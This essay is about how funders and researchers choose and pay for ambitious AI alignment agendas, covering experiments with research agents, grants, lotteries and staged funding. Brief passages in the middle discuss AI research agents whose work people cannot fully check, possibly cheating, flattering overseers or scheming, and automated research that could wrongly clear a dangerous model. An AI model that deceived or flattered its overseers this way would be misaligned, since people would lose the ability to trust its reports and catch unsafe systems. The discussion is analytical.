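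All of these tasks gave the agents a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked authors of the papers to review the results. One question, from researchers at the AI Security Institute, was about the characters that language models adopt and how well people can control them, one of the areas Resolution hopes to study.

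The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of hours of computation, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But each agent started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial datasets, and gave it up within ten hours. Neither fundamentally changed direction after that, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

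Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. Repeating one test with a different company's model gave much the same result, but developers have since released stronger models. Giving up after disappointing results is a particularly bad failure for long shots. The first results of an ambitious agenda usually disappoint, and an agent that abandons it at that point will drift towards safer work, just as people do. More recent evidence also points to a weakness in coming up with ideas. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) studied agents that create tests for AI models and found that people were still pivotal in directing the agents, especially at the idea stage.

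The experiments therefore give only weak support to the hope that AI will finish the long shots, but they give better support to another argument for pursuing them. Wen and colleagues point out that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour taken from "vaguer, riskier bets". If agents can soon do most research that has a clear score, an experienced person adds less by doing it and should move to work the agents do badly. That work includes some long shots, but much of it is of other kinds, such as designing better tests or judging whether a good score means anything.

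### Hiring workers nobody can fully check

A mistaken judgement about safety, unlike a failed proof, may go unnoticed until it is too late. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), four researchers at the AI Security Institute argue that automated research could lead people to believe a dangerous model is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. One of the four, Geoffrey Irving, is now at Resolution.

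They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a test on today's models implies about future ones. Training agents on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, and produce too much work for anyone to read carefully.

Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about 0.0006%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and a false assumption would lead them all to clear the model. Then the chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more hidden dependencies of this kind than human research, because the agents share training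 data and may be copies of the same model.

People face some of these problems whenever they delegate. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind and led the writing of its safety plan, compares using AI for alignment research to hiring. He wants to hire capable people, including some more capable than himself, and accepts the risk that someone's work will look good only because he is bad at judging it. He thinks the risk is greater with AI but calls for the same general approach. He also objects when people describe his company's plan as having AI do its alignment homework, since nobody would describe a manager's plan as "hire people".

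Kokotajlo replied that the new employees would be ten thousand copies of one person, each thinking 50 times faster than everyone else, and that some of them would be choosing and training the next recruits. A bad early choice could then spread through the whole organisation. Shah answered that human employees also cheat, flatter their managers and prepare for interviews, and that companies cope. He thinks employers have far more ways to check and correct AI workers than human ones. But he agreed that good behaviour so far is little evidence about scheming, because AI systems are not yet very capable.

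Shah's comparison is persuasive for research that someone can check, which includes most of what agents have done well. It is weaker for the theory of superintelligence, where an employer may not find out for years whether a new hire was any good. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), points out, however, that people can evaluate the process that produced a piece of research as well as the research itself. Many of the same difficulties will also slow automated work on AI capabilities, so companies will have commercial reasons to solve some of them. They will have less reason to solve those peculiar to alignment, where nobody can safely run the final test.

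### Whether AI widens the search

Long shots are worth most when they differ from everything else, so it matters whether AI spreads research out or bunches it together. The broadest evidence comes from Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), who analysed 41.3 million natural science papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a fall of almost 5% in the range of topics that scientists collectively studied, probably because AI tools work best where there is already plenty of data, so people who use them move towards established questions.

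The narrowing is modest, and productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. Most of the papers also predate agents that choose their own experiments. But those agents cluster around the same ideas much more strongly. In the April experiment, agents left to pick their own directions soon converged on a few, such as having a model train on its own outputs. In the later experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) belonged to one family, and 95% of those for reducing power-seeking belonged to another. The agents had mostly followed the dominant literature.

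People can counteract this, but the two experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether doing so helps. In April, giving each of the nine agents a different broad direction kept their ideas varied and led to faster progress and a better final score. In the later experiment, giving five agents different human ideas made no difference. Two other agents could proceed only with methods that another model rated as novel. Their best methods did at least as well on the main tests, but in a separate audit the one for power-seeking did much better than usual and the one for sycophancy did worse. The problems in the later experiment were well studied, so the standard approach may already have been good.

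Neither experiment could measure the main benefit of variety in alignment research, which is protection against a false assumption that everyone shares. Both scored methods on existing tests, so guarding against a problem the tests leave out would not raise a method's score.

AI could also let the field pursue more agendas by making unpopular work affordable. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of their agents at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At those rates, 2,000 hours of work would cost $8,000 instead of $300,000. A funder could then support dozens of agendas that no one wants to spend a career on, as long as somebody was available to judge the results. An agenda like Steven Byrnes's, which lacks people more than money, might benefit most.

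But dozens of agendas run by the same model are not independent attempts. Suppose each of the twenty long shots still has a 5% chance of success overall, but there is a 50% chance that the AI doing the research has a blind spot that ruins all of them. The chance of at least one success then falls from 64% to 44%. Resolution plans to have models from different families check each other's work, which should catch some of these errors. It also wants its research directors to have considerable autonomy, because it believes that safety research inside the AI companies has already narrowed to too few bets.

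## How funders and researchers can choose among long shots

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for people seeking grants in technical AI safety, said that the foundation, now Coefficient Giving, would set a high bar for proposals under "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence". The foundation planned to give about $40 million over five months across all 21 areas in the guide, according to its *Request for Proposals*. In 2026 it gave four times as much to Resolution alone.

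### What funders pay for

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Neither condition concerns research results, so they protect Coefficient Giving if Resolution fails to grow, but not if its ideas fail. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

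Some of them will work on agent foundations. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen introduces five researchers who will continue the kind of theory that MIRI used to do, with projects on concepts, trust and game theory. Gillen thinks this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally ranks efforts to slow the race above technical safety research. The largest grant in the field therefore supports at least one long shot that, according to someone working on it, may not have enough time to succeed.

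Coefficient Giving was already funding other ambitious work. Max Nadeau, a grantmaker, put the total at about $40 million over a year. In the discussion under *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), he explained that he had counted grants to people who were trying to reduce the risk of misalignment, knew the debates on LessWrong well, and used mathematical methods to make safety more certain. The total was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large safety funder, spends in a year. Nadeau did not think it was enough, or that it settled whether funders discourage ambition. Stan reports that Redwood, whose research is more incremental, runs on a $36 million grant from the same foundation.

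The British government's Alignment Project funds outside research in fields including complexity theory and game theory. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the fund at more than £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. Resolution, whose founders include people who ran the project, puts it at £30 million. OpenAI presents its contribution partly as insurance, since independent and "uncorrelated" work would matter most if current methods failed to scale. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 and sought mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave.

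Much smaller grants are available too. Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, typically awards $30,000 to $100,000 through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, along with computing and office space in San Francisco or Berlin. It looks for high-risk, high-reward projects but gives priority to those with concrete milestones in the next one to three years. A cheap, strange experiment can meet both criteria, but a project that needs ten years of theory probably can't.

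### Too few judges

More money is now available for ambitious research, but somebody still has to choose which researchers get it. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people do this job worldwide and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That comes to between $17 million and $33 million each. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to reach anyone because there are so few grantmakers. The shortage will probably get worse as donations grow. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of theirs.

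Even fewer people can judge an ambitious agenda. A commenter in the Braun thread who goes by yams thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the typical proposal, even with a lot of effort. Those people often have strong opinions that count against it, and they have their own agendas to pursue. yams would want the same 10 or 20 people to judge the proposals and do nearly everything else, though yams had never taken part in a funding decision about such a project. Braun complained instead that funders ask leading interpretability researchers about far fewer proposals than those researchers could handle. Both may be right, because interpretability has many more experts than an unusual theory, which may have only three.

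Experts can also understand a proposal and still disagree about it. A specialist in debate and a specialist in agent foundations start from different views of what would solve alignment, so each may see the other's best idea as a distraction. Asking more experts doesn't remove that disagreement, and averaging their scores tends to favour proposals that no expert strongly objects to.

Training people to judge research is difficult for much the same reason as judging it. One commenter, yams, said that MATS, the mentoring programme, had put a lot of effort into teaching "research taste" (the ability to sense which problems are worth attacking), with mixed results. Another, Andrii Vasylenko, thought the effort had failed because nobody had good enough feedback to tell whether anyone's taste had improved.

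Funders could at least stop rejecting good ideas because the wrong person proposed them. *What's wrong with grantmaking* suggests judging a project's value separately from the applicant's ability to carry it out, and finding someone else to do it if necessary. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to start ambitious safety projects, similarly seeks founders for problems "that no one owns". I expect recruiting someone else to work better for a new testing organisation than for a theory, because the theory's inventor may be the only person who knows what to try next.

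Safety funding that grew quickly could also shrink quickly. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the grantmaking platform Manifund, wrote a list of open questions for a strategy summit in October 2026 and collected comments from about five people. His first question was how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude's estimate was 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less then.

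That may be true of work on present models, but the opposite is true of long shots. A crash would probably delay powerful AI, giving an eight-year agenda the time it needs. Its funding could therefore disappear when it had the best chance of succeeding. A funder can guard against this by keeping the money for later years in something other than AI shares.

### Backing people who have chosen well

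Coefficient Giving confirmed a grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation, while an applicant to the Foresight Institute waits about three months after the deadline for a decision on perhaps $50,000. Coefficient Giving could presumably move so fast because it already knew the work of Resolution's founders. Past work is a reasonable guide to whether someone can run a project, as Sempere's review of speculative grants suggested, but a poorer guide to whether a new idea is right.

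Funders can also look for good track records among the people who choose projects. Manifund gives experts, called regrantors, budgets to spend on promising projects. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, puts these budgets at $50,000 to $400,000. Regrantors who make good choices can receive more money. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* compares this to a prediction market, where accurate forecasters gain influence over time.

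The platform's best example is Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn and has since merged into Resolution. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023, its first funding. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* treats that grant like an early stake in a company and calculates that it would now be worth $7.6 million, 53 times the original amount. That is more than the $5.2 million the programme had given out in total.

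This is a fundraising post, and the calculation depends on another funder's decision. It shows that the regrantors spotted a group that Coefficient Giving would later like, which takes skill. But the return would still be 53-fold if Timaeus's theory turned out to be useless for alignment. Manifund is more cautious about its early grants to Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, because Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere.

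Hits are also too rare for funders to identify good judges quickly. Suppose half of regrantors are skilled, and 10% of their grants succeed, compared with 5% of other regrantors' grants. After ten grants, a skilled regrantor has a 65% chance of at least one hit, and an unskilled one has a 40% chance. Seeing at least one hit should therefore raise a funder's confidence that the regrantor is skilled only from 50% to 62%.

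### Paying in stages

A funder who can't tell in advance which projects will succeed can make small first grants and continue only the projects that do well. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes one such scheme, the Laude Institute's partly public Moonshots. A committee gives eight teams $250,000 each, and after six months the teams compete for a $10 million round lasting several years. Bak-Coleman thinks this treats science like a startup accelerator and favours topics that industry likes. Another worry for alignment is that competing after six months rewards whatever a team can demonstrate by then.

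Funders can instead use the first stage to pay for the preparation that makes a fair test possible. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare a study of English-language news systems, which has data and measures ready, with a study of news in a small language, which might need a year to create them. Reviewers reasonably call the English study more feasible, but if they always do, the small language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. An alignment agenda can stay neglected for the same reason.

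The option to stop changes the value of a long shot. Suppose an agenda costs $10 million, including $1 million for the first year, and has a 5% chance of success, which the funder values at $150 million. Paying for everything at once loses $2.5 million on average, since 5% of $150 million is $7.5 million.

Now suppose the funder pays for the first year and then applies a test. Agendas that would eventually succeed pass it 80% of the time, and agendas that would fail pass it 20% of the time. The chance of passing is:

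0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%

An agenda that passes has a 17% chance of success, so the remaining $9 million is well spent. One that doesn't pass has a 1.3% chance, so the funder should stop. The average value after costs is:

0.04 × $150 million − $1 million − 0.23 × $9 million = $2.9 million

| How the funder pays | Average cost | Chance of success | Average value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
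| Everything at once | $10.0 million | 5% | −$2.5 million |
| In stages, with the test above | $3.1 million | 4% | $2.9 million |
| In stages, with a weaker test | $3.8 million | 2.5% | About zero |
| In stages, but half the failures continue | $6.5 million | 4.5% | $0.2 million |

Half of the good agendas and 30% of the bad ones pass the weaker test, which eliminates the gain. These rates may be realistic for theoretical work, where good ideas often disappoint at first. The last row uses the better test but assumes that the funder is reluctant to stop projects and continues half of those that fail. This also removes most of the benefit, which is a good reason to write down the conditions for continuing before the first payment.

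ARC's goal of matching random sampling would make a good funding condition, because it would be clear if ARC missed it. Funders would find it much harder to name a result that work on a new theory of concepts should produce within a year. For agendas like that, a funder might do better to pay for several years and accept the risk than to invent a milestone that counts the team's papers.

Staging also lets the same budget support more agendas. With $100 million, the funder could fully fund ten independent agendas and have a 40% chance of at least one success, or start about 32 with staged funding and have a 73% chance. But the larger portfolio needs 32 capable teams for the first year, and alignment has a greater shortage of people than of money.

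Researchers also have to be willing to start on a long shot. Someone who leaves a company job for one year of funding has a strong incentive to choose a project that will pass the test, even if it is unimportant. The funder can reduce that pressure by continuing to pay salaries after it stops a project. If it promised a further $500,000 in pay to any team whose agenda failed the test, the staged grant would still be worth about $2.5 million on average.

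### Lotteries, prizes and more funders

Reviewers seem to be better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones, so some funders choose by lottery among the proposals that pass a basic check. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this for its exploratory grants since 2013. How much a lottery loses depends on how well the ranking predicts results. If scores and results have a correlation of 0.1, as they did at the venture capital firm described earlier, choosing the top-rated of ten sound proposals raises the expected result by only 0.15 standard deviations over a random choice. With a correlation of 0.26, the gain is 0.4, which makes a lottery harder to justify.

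Lotteries can also save time. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, 300 people each spend a day applying for a fellowship that pays one salary for a year, so the applications take more working days than the fellowship funds. Cutts (2026), in *Journalism grants fund great work*, proposes awarding small journalism grants by lottery, based on applicants' existing portfolios, to make applying easier. Neither example shows that lotteries produce better research. Lotteries also help most when there are more sound proposals than money to fund them, whereas alignment's large funders have more money than sound proposals. A lottery makes more sense for small grants to people without a track record.

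Funders who offer prizes don't have to predict who will succeed, but they do have to recognise success. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge, which it could judge by looking for cases where they would fail. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, mostly in awards of $5,000 to $20,000. Nobody solved the problem, but the contest was a cheap way to collect ideas and find people.

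A prize for a whole agenda would be much less practical. If the research costs $300,000 and has a 5% chance of success, the prize must be $6 million for an attempt to break even on average, and the researcher still needs income in the meantime. Prizes are better suited to precise problems, such as the complexity theory conjectures that have come out of work on heuristic arguments, though AI systems may soon win many of those prizes. Manifund has tried several schemes, including paying for good work after the fact, and in *Why self-fund your regranting* it still calls the best way to allocate such money "an unsolved problem".

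An unusual agenda has a better chance of support when there are several funders, because only one of them has to like it. If each of five funders has an independent 20% chance of liking it, the chance that at least one does is 67%. If all five rely on the same adviser, the chance is 20%. Lightcone Commons, a platform run by the organisation behind LessWrong, lets funders share the cost of grants and defer to evaluators with strong records. This saves scarce expertise, but the more funders defer to the same evaluators, the less independent their decisions are.

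Some individual funders have unusual priorities. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* favours technical work ambitious enough to apply to strongly superintelligent systems, and preparation for scenarios in which there is more time for theory. Variety in funders' priorities is most useful for research that would do little harm if it failed. When a project could do serious damage, requiring a second approval is worthwhile even though it blocks some good ideas.

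### What one researcher should do

If twenty researchers each pursue an independent long shot with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%, but each researcher will probably fail. The researchers bear most of the losses in pay, credit and time, even though the whole field benefits from the variety of their work.

Braun guesses that Steven Byrnes could earn ten times as much at an AI company. This gives some idea of how much pay researchers give up, though Byrnes is only one person, and unusually able. Another commenter appreciated Braun's thanks to people who make such sacrifices, but noted that thanks don't help them pay rent. Resolution partly closes the gap by paying well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it won't match the shares that AI companies offer.

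Newcomers have less to gain from long shots. Jacob Pfau, now one of Resolution's founders, argued in the Braun thread that narrow projects are valuable because they give quick feedback, but that favouring them too much can distort a field's view of which problems matter. Adam Shai, who works on alignment theory, observed that the people with the most ambitious programmes tend to have the least experience, and that researchers develop taste through experience. He thought it reasonable for ambitious proposals to face a higher bar.

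Newcomers who follow this advice will need positions afterwards. When it launched, Resolution did not plan to recruit people who still needed substantial mentoring, and it worried that this might reduce opportunities for them. Gillen has since written that Resolution's agent foundations team plans to hire interns and junior researchers later. Resolution is also interested in ways for the field to create positions for younger researchers with their own agendas.

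Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks that trying to be more ambitious often makes people's research worse, because they ignore interesting directions that they don't yet know how to scale up. He would rather encourage creative and beautiful research, which he expects to uncover more important phenomena in the long run. This fits Shlegeris's complaint that an air of ambition harmed interpretability. But curiosity doesn't reliably lead people to the problems that most need solving, and alignment researchers may not have enough time for Ngo's approach to produce results.

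A researcher can combine safe and risky work. Loeb (2010), in *Taking "The Road Not Taken"*, advised young astrophysicists to divide their time like an investment portfolio. He thought most of them spent 80% of it on safe topics, 15% on moderately risky ones and 5% on very risky ones, and recommended 50%, 30% and 20% instead. The Big Bang and dark matter both began as risky ideas and became standard, while astronomers abandoned steady-state cosmology, the theory that the universe has always looked much the same.

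The advice comes from a banquet lecture, and Loeb offered no data for either set of percentages. He also disagreed with Shai about experience, which he thought could help people discard bad ideas but could also prejudice them against a discovery. His warning against speculation that rests on other speculation applies directly to alignment. If an agenda depends on two unproven ideas, each with an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is 1%.

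A fifth of a working week is one day. At that rate, an agenda that needs eight years of full-time work would take forty, so Loeb's portfolio doesn't leave enough time to finish a long shot. One day a week is enough, though, to look for a quick test that the idea could fail. If the idea passes, the researcher has a reason to work on it full time and a result to show a funder.
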